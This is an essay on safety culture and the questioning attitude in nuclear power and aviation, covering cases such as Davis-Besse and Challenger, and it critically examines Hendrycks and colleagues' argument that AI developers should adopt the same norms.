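# Safety culture and a questioning attitude as norms for AI labs and machine learning research

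## What safety culture and a questioning attitude mean in nuclear power and aviation

Safety culture is the shared values and behaviour by which an organisation puts safety above competing goals, such as output or cost. The term comes from the nuclear industry, which adopted it after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and has since spread to airlines, hospitals and other hazardous work. A questioning attitude, one part of safety culture, is the habit of challenging existing conditions and activities to find discrepancies before they cause an error. In recent years Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, and several colleagues have argued that companies building advanced AI need both. Both terms have more specific meanings in the fields they came from than the words suggest.

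### Definitions and origins

Two American bodies wrote the definitions of safety culture in common use. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an industry organisation that electricity utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the government regulator. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) and the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, in force since 2011, define safety culture in the same words, as the "core values and behaviors" that result when leaders and individuals collectively commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals" in order to protect people and the environment.

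The words about competing goals matter most. The NRC adds that the traits of a good culture are particularly important when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. It is hard to judge a plant's culture when nobody is pressing for output. INPO sees less conflict and calls safety, production and cost control "quite complementary" goals. That may be true over decades, but it is less true in the last week of a shutdown that is running late.

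The idea of safety culture predates the term. The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, produced for President Carter in 1979 by a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the regulator and probably the industry had to change their organisation, their procedures and "above all" their attitudes. The commission's *Attitudes and Practices* found that years of operation without injury to the public had turned a belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction, and that people with that conviction did not take steps that could have prevented the accident.

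An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same group conceded that nobody agreed on what the term meant, and defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided safety culture into a framework, which management must provide, and the response of staff who work within it. It expected most managers to say "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

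INPO turned all this into eight principles in 2004. The NRC had a separate scheme for its inspectors, and INPO admits that the two vocabularies confused the plants. The NRC's 2011 statement listed nine traits. Regulators, industry and members of the public then worked out a common language in NRC workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture in the ROP*, a training text for inspectors, the result was the nine traits plus a tenth, decision-making. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart, published its own *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2013. The two INPO lists match up as follows.

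| INPO principle (2004) | Closest place among the ten traits (2012) |
|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | Personal accountability |
| Leaders' commitment | Leadership accountability |
| Trust | Respectful work environment |
| Safety-first decisions | Decision-making |
| Nuclear technology as special | Now an attribute of questioning attitude |
| Questioning attitude | Questioning attitude |
| Organisational learning | Continuous learning |
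| Constant examination | Now an attribute of leadership accountability |
| No separate principle | Safety communication; problem identification and resolution; environment for raising concerns; work processes |

The additions in the last row are mainly ways to get a concern to someone who will act on it. The regulator had seen the need for these at the Millstone plant, where whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, and in 1996 it issued a policy on the freedom to raise concerns.

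The NRC's 2014 leaflet *Safety Culture Trait Talk* states that the agency's safety culture policy "is not a regulation". Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, ridiculed the NRC for declaring positive safety cultures "swell" while requiring nobody to have one. He is right that the policy is not legally binding, but his criticism understates what the NRC does in practice. According to the NRC, its oversight of reactors has since 2006 included a process for deciding when a plant's culture needs an evaluation, and inspectors tag their findings with cultural causes such as complacency.

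### The parts of a questioning attitude

The NRC defines a questioning attitude as one in which people "avoid complacency" and keep challenging the conditions and activities around them to find discrepancies that could lead to a mistake or a wrong action. INPO wants staff to guard against complacency by planning for mistakes and hidden faults "even while expecting successful outcomes", which in practice means inspecting the work site every time, however often the job has gone well. Challenging conditions means asking whether they are as they should be, and INPO also wants staff to challenge anomalies and assumptions, including those of their superiors. A discrepancy is a difference between what the plant is doing and what people would expect from the procedure, the drawing or the physics. A questioning attitude therefore involves specific questions that someone can investigate and answer,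 rather than general doubt about nuclear power.

INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009) translates this into conduct for each rank. Among the things it expects of ordinary workers:

- Before starting, ask "What is the most likely undesired consequence of this action?"
- Check the job site and correct whatever is not as expected.
- Seek advice when unsure, and stop if the plant's condition does not match expectations.
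- Stay more than one error away from a serious event, and where a job leaves a single barrier, keep that period short.
- Question decision-makers whose choices appear contrary to nuclear safety until the basis is clear.
- Report problems and near misses promptly, and use the employee concerns process if line managers do not deal with them.

Managers in turn have a duty to reward people who report concerns or stop work. INPO also asks for a "conservative bias", which means that staff must determine that an action is safe in order to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop. This is probably the hardest demand in these documents to meet, because people under schedule pressure tend to start asking for proof that an action is unsafe before they will stop.

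The NRC leaflet illustrates the failure with an invented case. A hospital has just upgraded the software of a radiotherapy machine, and an error message blocks the transfer of a patient's treatment plan. After several failed attempts, the physicist types the plan in by hand. A bug silently resets one parameter, and the radiation reaches the wrong tissue. The physicist treated the error message as an obstacle, although it was the only warning of the problem.

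### Davis-Besse

The standard real example is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio that FirstEnergy operated. Its cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in its thick steel lid, called the vessel head. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes and turns to steam, leaving boric acid behind. Under some conditions, the acid corrodes carbon steel quickly.

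In March 2002, a nozzle on the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant tipped sideways during a repair. Workers looked underneath and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. It went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held the coolant in, and it was not designed to bear that load.

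Staff had been looking at the evidence for years. Videotapes from the 1996 refuelling shutdown showed a light dusting of boric acid on the head, with some rust-red deposits. In 1998 a high proportion of the deposits were red or brown. By 2000 those inspecting the head described "mountains" of boric acid, and the camera got stuck. Boric acid also fouled the air coolers. After a first cleaning in November 1998, crews cleaned them another 27 times by May 2001. The system engineer told the NRC task force that as soon as one cleaning ended, he opened the ticket for the next. Rust was clogging the filters of the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks. In the last four months of 1998, unexplained leakage rose roughly tenfold.

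Each sign had a plausible explanation. The acid was assumed to have come from flanges above the head, which had leaked before. Dry boric acid was not expected to corrode a hot surface. The extra leakage was attributed to a relief valve. A FirstEnergy spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that some of the acid probably did come from a flange, and that industry experience suggested such deposits were "not necessarily a problem". The industry and its regulator had agreed as early as 1993 that inspections would reveal a leaking nozzle well before serious damage occurred.

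But the explanations stopped fitting the evidence. The NRC task force pointed out that staff had found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. Staff took the deposits' brown colour as a sign of age, but it came from corroding steel. After they fixed the relief valve in May 1999, leakage stayed at three to five times its old average. The plant responded by installing air filters, moving the monitors' sampling points, and obtaining a licence amendment that made a forced shutdown less likely when monitors failed.

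A questioning attitude would have changed particular decisions here. Someone would have asked in 1998 where the acid was coming from if the flanges were dry, and in 1999 what was rusting. Before the restart in 2000, INPO's burden of proof would have required the plant to show that the head was sound, which it could not do without cleaning and viewing the centre. An engineer had recorded in 1996 that the small access holes allowed inspection of only 50 to 60 percent of the surface. The plant had cancelled a 1990 proposal to cut larger openings, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times. The NRC task force judged the event preventable and named the lack of a questioning attitude among managers and staff as one of many causes. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002), Jack Grobe, who led the NRC's oversight panel, said that everyone in the industry knows metal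 cracks and boric acid corrodes, and that the real cause was that people had let it go on for years.

Hindsight can make the warning signs in this story look more obvious than they were. The regulator held the same beliefs as the plant. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that NRC inspectors also knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but missed their importance. Tests had shown that leaking nozzles could corrode steel at about four inches a year, but few people at the NRC knew of the results, and one engineer at the plant had never read the industry's own safety assessments of nozzle cracking. Asking questions is of limited use to people who lack the facts they need to recognize an alarming answer.

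There was also dishonesty, which a questioning attitude does not correct. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) recounts that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator to keep the plant running. NRC documents differ on how severe the damage was. The digest says it could have led to "a major public safety event", whereas the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says the consequences of a failure would have stayed within regulatory limits.

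### Aviation: speaking up, reporting and just culture

Airlines had a different problem from Davis-Besse, where nobody pressed the right question. Their junior crew saw the danger but could not get the captain to act. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, faulted the captain for not responding to his crew and the crew for not getting their concern across.

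NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and in 1981 United began training its crews in what became crew resource management. Captains learn to invite challenges and treat them as information. Junior crew members learn to state a concern, propose a remedy, and repeat themselves more bluntly if nothing happens. Airlines made these challenges part of the job, so a first officer who speaks up is following procedure and needs less courage to do it.

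Training one crew does not help crews at other airlines who will face the same hazard. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks before, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its analysts remove names before they share a report.

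Pilots also have an incentive to report. If the FAA finds a violation, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days escapes the fine or licence suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation even when it waives the penalty.

That bargain rests on the idea of a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but can still be punished for recklessness. The British psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He explicitly ruled out a blanket amnesty, because staff lose faith in a system that excuses everything. One of his tests, the substitution test, is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would likely have done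 the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual teaches nothing. Participants in a 2010 NRC workshop described "just culture" more loosely as a non-punitive response to error, which leaves out the harder part of the idea. Someone has to decide whether an act was an honest mistake or reckless, and staff will report only if they trust whoever decides.

### High reliability organisations

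From the mid-1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants to learn how some organisations run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. They called them high reliability organisations, or HROs. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two scholars of management, condensed the findings into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

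- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat a small lapse or near miss as a symptom of something wrong in the system.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They distrust the ready explanation and keep rival ones alive.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers attend to what is actually happening at the front line.
- **Commitment to resilience.** The organisation practises containing errors and recovering from them, on the assumption that some will get through.
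- **Deference to expertise.** In a crisis, decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

Reluctance to simplify is close to what Davis-Besse lacked when staff there settled on a leaking flange as the explanation. Resilience and deference to expertise go beyond a questioning attitude, because they concern what an organisation does after questioning reveals a problem. The principles describe organisations that were already doing well, so they cannot by themselves show that another organisation would become safer by copying them.

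### What a questioning attitude is not

People often confuse the questioning attitude with three neighbouring ideas. One is the security mindset, a term that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 2008. Someone with a security mindset asks how an intelligent attacker could make a system fail, and assumes that the attacker will. A plant operator with a questioning attitude asks whether something has gone wrong by itself. This difference affects what counts as evidence. Boric acid corrosion does not depend on the inspection schedule, so a good inspection record gives an operator useful evidence about it, whereas an adversary may choose the route that inspections miss.

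Amy Edmondson of Harvard defined psychological safety in 1999 as a shared belief among team members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. In a study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety engaged in more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety makes questions easier to ask, but it doesn't ensure that anyone asks them. The inspectors on the Davis-Besse tapes freely expressed astonishment, but this did not lead to an investigation. The NRC similarly warns that an environment in which employees feel free to raise concerns is only one attribute of safety culture.

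Some groups try to encourage a questioning attitude by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth with Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups containing a dissenter who really held the minority view with groups containing a devil's advocate assigned to argue for it. The group either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that it agreed with the assigned position, or knew that it contradicted it. Participants produced more and better solutions with an authentic dissenter than with any of the three kinds of advocate, including the one known to believe the assigned position.

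In a companion experiment the same year, Nemeth, Brown, Rogers and Joanie Connell found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think up further arguments for the view they already held, likely because listeners discount an objection they know someone was told to make. These were laboratory groups generating ideas, which is very different from working in a control room. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments, however, found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. An assigned critic is probably better than none, but a weak substitute for a colleague who has seen rust in the filter and wants to know where it came from.

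## The argument that AI developers need the same culture

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made the fullest case for bringing these habits into AI companies. All three were at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. They sort the dangers of advanced AI into malicious use, a race between developers, rogue AI systems, and "organizational risks", meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations building it. The argument about culture concerns these accidents. Set out as premises, it runs:

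1. Catastrophes happen even when no rival is pushing people to hurry and nobody intends harm.
2. Accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, so organisations should also aim to stop them from growing into catastrophes.
3. Some organisations run complex and hazardous systems without catastrophe, and they owe this partly to culture and procedure.
4. AI is less reliable and less well understood than a nuclear reactor, so its developers need such a culture even more.

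They write that people in a strong safety culture "view safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work". Their definition of a questioning attitude closely follows the nuclear regulator's. They also want a security mindset, because someone may attack an AI system.

### Catastrophe without competition

The main examples for the first premise are two disasters of 1986. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January, killing its crew of seven, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race had largely died down by then and that Chernobyl was a state project with no foreign competitor. The model answer for students in *Organizational Risks*, on the AI Safety Book's website, is that organisational negligence caused the Challenger disaster, "not competition".

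According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee said NASA was trying to turn itself into a "quasicompetitive business operation", and admitted that Congress had added to the pressure by expecting internationally competitive flight costs. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, nine flights in 1985 had already stretched the system, and NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986. The commission also reported that some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the disaster, fatigue and shift work contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle's scheduled lift-off.

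Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "launch culture" at NASA, in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety, and they distinguish this from competition. The distinction is weak, because NASA was selling launches to satellite companies and trying to match foreign prices.

At Chernobyl, the pressure came from the electricity grid. Staff had planned a safety test for the afternoon of 25 April, while shutting the reactor down for maintenance. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep supplying power, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that Hendrycks and colleagues call "inadequately prepared". That crew ran the test at about 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700. The reactor was unstable at low power, and its shutdown rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had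 seen the rod problem at another plant in 1983 but had not fixed it. The IAEA's advisory group revised its account of the accident in 1992, putting more weight on these design faults and blaming a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as operators.

A questioning attitude might have stopped the test at 200 megawatts, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but it would have done more good in the design office three years earlier.

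Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two accidents from 1979: Three Mile Island, and an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. The laboratory had no commercial competitors, but it was a secret military facility during the Cold War, so it is an odd example of an accident without competitive pressure.

Hendrycks and colleagues use examples including NASA and Chernobyl to show that catastrophes occur even when competitive pressure is low. Both faced plenty of pressure from other sources, so they support only the narrower claim that organisations can have catastrophes without a commercial competitor, because governments, customers and managers also set deadlines. If that is right, ending the race between AI companies would not by itself make them careful.

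### Normalisation of deviance

The Challenger disaster is better evidence that culture matters than that pressure was absent. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it.

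The two investigations disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Rogers Commission stressed that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers were still objecting. The House committee thought communication was not the underlying problem, because information about the joint had reached all levels of shuttle management and headquarters had received a detailed briefing. Nobody suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA chose to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs. If the committee is right, better channels for raising concerns would not have been enough, because managers had heard the concern but not grasped how serious it was.

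The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as the normalisation of deviance, which means coming to accept a known departure from the standard because nothing bad has followed yet. By design, gas should not have damaged the O-rings. When shuttles came back safely with damaged rings, engineers and managers revised their view of how much damage was acceptable, and each safe return made the next decision easier. They did this largely within the rules, and the House committee itself found that the formal readiness review for Challenger had followed established procedure.

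Columbia broke up in 2003, after NASA had similarly become used to foam from the fuel tank striking the shuttle. One disaster and two thorough investigations had evidently not changed the agency's culture permanently. In NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan warned that the agency still faced economic strain and schedule pressure, and that accidents tend to recur under those conditions.

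### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The second premise comes from another sociologist, Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators a valve was closed. Safeguards can make things worse by adding complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, note that two pressure gauges at the plant gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion.

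Hendrycks and colleagues add harms that took years to discover, such as those from leaded petrol and thalidomide. They also cite KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, which amateurs learned to beat by exploiting a hidden flaw. These cases support the claim that new technologies bring surprises, but they are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because tight coupling played no part in them.

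Hendrycks and colleagues also don't show how tightly coupled AI development is. A company can quickly withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, once someone has copied them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object more generally that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. That would weaken the premise but strengthen the case for culture, because culture can do more about known hazards than about unknown ones.

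The third premise relies on research into high reliability organisations, which seems to contradict Perrow. If aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers can avoid serious accidents for decades, accidents in such systems do not seem inevitable. But researchers picked these organisations because of their good records. Suppose a hundred organisations each run a 5 percent risk of a serious accident every year. After twenty years, about 36 of them will have had none, and a researcher who visited only those 36 would probably find habits to admire, even though they ran the same risk as the rest. Davis-Besse had no serious accident during the years when acid was eating through its reactor lid, but only because a thin steel lining held.

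Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is more cautious than the 2023 paper. Several of the admired organisations have had multiple near misses. A follower of Perrow can credit luck for avoiding disaster, while a defender can credit the organisations' precautions. Hendrycks concludes that the debate "remains unsettled".

Air traffic control handles far too many flights for luck to explain its safety record. But as Hendrycks notes, it may be loosely coupled, because controllers leave spare time between landings to absorb delays and errors. If so, Perrow's theory does not predict regular disasters there. The theory applies best to tightly coupled systems such as nuclear weapons and reactors, where serious accidents are rare enough that a clean record could much more easily be luck.

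Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. A reliable organisation starts with sound procedures that people follow. Over the years, staff find quicker ways of working, a good record makes them complacent, and practice drifts from the written rules. Then an emergency requires close coordination, which they can no longer manage. On this view, an accident may be inevitable given enough time, but the system could be retired long before one happens.

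This is plausible, and it fits both shuttle disasters. It also makes the theory of reliable organisations hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any organisation that has an accident had already stopped being reliable.

The argument about AI requires only that culture affects how often accidents happen and how far they spread, so it doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. The detailed histories of Davis-Besse and Challenger support that claim about culture better than lists of what successful organisations have in common.

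### Does less understanding mean more need for culture?

Hendrycks and colleagues base the fourth premise on a comparison with nuclear reactors. Reactors rest on well-established theory and their builders test components to extremes, whereas AI developers cannot fully explain how their systems work. In one case, a mistake in OpenAI's code made a model learn the opposite of what its trainers wanted, and the training continued overnight. If engineers cannot calculate in advance what a system will do, they depend more on staff who notice odd behaviour and stop to investigate.

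Ignorance also makes that culture harder to build. Hendrycks acknowledges this in the textbook's list of criticisms of the research on reliable organisations. Those organisations usually had near-complete knowledge of their technology, and their processes had stayed much the same for decades, so staff could learn from errors. An operator has to know what to expect in order to spot a discrepancy. The fourth premise therefore strengthens the case for AI developers to want a safety culture, but it also makes the existing model of safety culture less likely to work for them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the practices of reliable organisations are "not a panacea" and that AI developers must go beyond them.

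### Can a culture survive competition?

The 2023 paper's chapter on the AI race raises a more awkward problem. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic genuinely care about safety, but say that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", which force companies to move ever faster or perish. Safety culture consists largely of shared values. If competition always overrides them, it is hard to see why anyone should work on the culture of a single company.

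The best reply starts with the regulation that Hendrycks and colleagues propose in the same chapter, which would hold all developers to a common standard so that a careful company does not lose out to a careless one. Airlines compete hard and are still very safe, partly because they all face the same aviation rules. Culture is still needed alongside regulation, because an inspector can require a test but only the staff can decide to take a strange result seriously.

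A company can also write some of its culture into procedure. A rule that no training run starts without a safety argument still applies when the employee who proposed it is tired or outvoted. Many accidents also harm the company that has them, so competition does not always reward carelessness.

This reply saves the argument but limits it. It makes culture a complement to regulation, and leaves a company with a good culture but reckless, unregulated rivals in a difficult position. The sentence about values that "do not stand a chance" is also too strong. If it were literally true, no one could expect employees to keep up even precautions that take little time or money.

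### One layer of defence or a cause behind them all

In one of its two treatments of safety culture, the textbook uses the Swiss cheese model, which pictures defences as slices with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. Hendrycks makes culture one slice, alongside others such as testing by outside attackers and information security. He suggests that each added layer can often remove about 90 percent of the remaining risk.

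A few pages later, he reports that safety engineers largely regard such models as "overly simplistic and outdated". He instead treats culture as a diffuse cause, one that changes the odds of many kinds of accident without directly producing any particular one. His analogy is a crowded party where people keep spilling drinks. The host could ask the clumsiest guests to be careful, but a bigger room would help more. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had already treated culture this way and quoted the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that it is "the most important to fix" to prevent future accidents.

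The two treatments give very different estimates of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that three layers each miss 10 percent of hazards and that their failures are independent. The share of hazards that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose the company's culture is weak a tenth of the time, perhaps in the weeks before a big release, and that each layer then misses 50 percent. For the average miss rate to stay at 10 percent, each layer must miss about 5.6 percent the rest of the time.

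| | Good times (90%) | Weak times (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer misses | 5.6% | 50% | 10% |
| Gets through three layers | 0.02% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Gets through four layers | 0.001% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

About 1.3 percent of hazards now get through all three layers, roughly 13 times as many as before, even though each layer is just as good on average. Nearly all of these get through during the weak periods. An auditor who measured each layer separately over a whole year would see no difference between the two companies.

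The difference also affects how a company should spend its money. A fourth layer with the same miss rate cuts the risk to a tenth if failures are independent, but only halves it if a weak culture links them. In the linked case, the company could do about as well by halving the time its culture is weak. That case is probably closer to the truth. At Davis-Besse, the same tolerance of unexplained acid affected the inspections, the air coolers and the leak monitors.

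### The risk officer who resigned

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate weak safety culture with an invented story. An AI company has hired a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one. The officer warns that the next model could help people hack into critical systems. The other executives are unworried, and one says that competitors have done much less. The officer reluctantly signs off. A few months after the release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the model to get surprisingly far into a bank's network. The company blocks that particular kind of help and changes little else.

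When the company plans a larger model, the officer asks for a delay. The chief executive replies, "That's what you said the last time, and it turned out to be fine." The officer resigns but stays silent because of a non-disparagement agreement, and a more agreeable replacement approves the plan. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

The chief executive's answer is a neat case of the normalisation of deviance, since he treats a near miss as proof of safety. The story also brings competition back in, through the executive who measures the company against its rivals. And it shows how little a risk officer can do alone, which is worth remembering because a chief risk officer is one of the authors' own recommendations. These are the main ones:

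- A senior executive, the chief risk officer, should assess risks and review decisions to train or deploy AI systems.
- An internal audit team should check whether risk management works, and should report directly to the board of directors.
- Before training or deploying a system, the company should have to give positive evidence that its plans are safe.
- A substantial share of staff and budget should go to safety research, "say, at least 30 percent of research scientists".

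The audit team would address part of the problem in the story, because the board would hear about the hacking risk from someone who does not work for the chief executive. The demand for positive evidence would address more of it. This is the burden of proof that INPO places on nuclear plants, and it would have required the executives to show that their safeguards were adequate before the officer had to show that they were inadequate. However, the proposals do not include a veto for the risk officer, so the chief executive could still go ahead if the board agreed.

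The 30 percent figure is a rough suggestion. Hendrycks and colleagues support it by saying that researchers publish fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every one on safety, which shows an imbalance but not what the right share would be.

### What counts as safety research

A quota for safety researchers also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. This would be a form of what Hendrycks and colleagues call safetywashing, which means overstating how much an organisation's work or procedures improve safety. A company might advertise better reasoning as better adherence to human values when the main effect is a more capable model.

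It is sometimes unclear whether a piece of work reduces the overall risk. Training a chatbot on users' preferences makes it less abusive, but also more capable, because users prefer clever answers. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that most companies judge such cases by "gut feeling, appeals to authority, and intuition".

Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a remedy the year before. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and to show that it improves safety more. They also designed a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their safety papers, with seven questions that need a written answer and eight boxes to tick. Researchers state how their work is meant to reduce existential risk, meaning a risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. They say which hazards it affects directly and which background factors, such as safety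 culture, it affects indirectly. They must also name a way the work could speed up dangerous capabilities, and say whether the results rest on strong assumptions and whether the method would reduce performance or cost a company money.

This turns the questioning attitude into a routine for machine learning research, much as a pre-job checklist does for a plant worker. Its reach is limited because it doesn't apply to the far more numerous researchers who work on capabilities. Authors also assess their own work, so an author who wants to safetywash a paper can do so in the answers.

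The questionnaire can still bring out points that an ordinary paper would omit. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled one in for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes AI systems harder to fool with altered inputs. They credited the method with improving safety without adding capabilities, since it makes a model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs and considerably more expensive to train. They ticked the box for competitive pressure for the same reason, and explained that this suggests companies will not use such a method "without firm regulations to require it".

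## How far the comparison with nuclear power and aviation holds

Investigators wrote the histories of Davis-Besse and Challenger after something had gone wrong, and nobody looks as hard for signs of a weak culture at a plant that has had no accident. A fairer test would be to measure culture at many plants at once and see whether the scores match the plants' safety records.

### Evidence from nuclear plants and airlines

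*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the average score of each American nuclear site on a safety culture survey with the site's safety record in 2010 and 2011. The survey went to about 100 randomly chosen workers at each of 63 sites, all but two in the country, in the summer of 2010. The 2,876 people who gave usable answers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale.

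Sites with higher safety culture scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns and fewer inspection findings about how they identified and fixed problems. The significant correlations for the overall score were moderate, between −0.26 and −0.45, so the score could account statistically for 7 to 21 percent of the variation between sites on those measures.

Of the nine aspects of culture in the survey, questioning attitude was one of the two that correlated with the most measures. It correlated most strongly with allegations, which are complaints that people take directly to the NRC. Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff go to the regulator when they have less confidence in the plant's own process.

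| Site's record | Correlation with questioning attitude, 2010 | Correlation with questioning attitude, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Unplanned shutdowns | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Inspection findings with a cultural cause | −0.47 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Human errors | −0.28 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Injuries to workers | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.33 |

It is hard to tell from these correlations what causes what. The survey ran from June to August, so roughly half of the 2010 record came before it. Staff may have rated their plant's culture lower because the plant had just had problems. That would explain why the link with inspection findings faded a year later, though not why the links with shutdowns and allegations lasted. Good management and funding might also improve both a plant's culture and its record without one causing the other. Morrow and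 colleagues accept that their data cannot establish cause, and that nobody knows whether the result extends to other industries. Their caution is more convincing because two of them worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which both promote safety culture.

Nearly all the nuclear workers agreed strongly that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, but their answers had little relation to how their site performed. Anyone surveying an AI company would probably learn very little by asking employees whether they personally care about safety.

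Three reviews that pooled studies from many industries found similar results, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 in size between safety culture and accidents or injuries. The correlations with safe behaviour were higher, at 0.43 to 0.61, but they relied on workers' reports of their own behaviour.

The evidence from aviation has a similar gap. The psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues, in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Crashes are too rare to show a difference easily, and once every large airline trains its crews, no untrained crews remain for comparison.

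The case for safety culture is good enough to justify trying it elsewhere, but nobody can say how much it reduces risk, even in the industries that invented it.

### Manheim's objections

The policy researcher David Manheim wants AI companies to have a safety culture, but in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) he gave several reasons why they will find it hard to build one.

Safety culture usually depends on agreement about the danger. Everyone at a reactor agrees that the core must not melt, whereas people who work on AI disagree about what to prevent. Kroll and colleagues, for example, regard fears of a future AI apocalypse as a distraction from the harm existing systems do, while Hendrycks and colleagues devote their whole paper to catastrophes.

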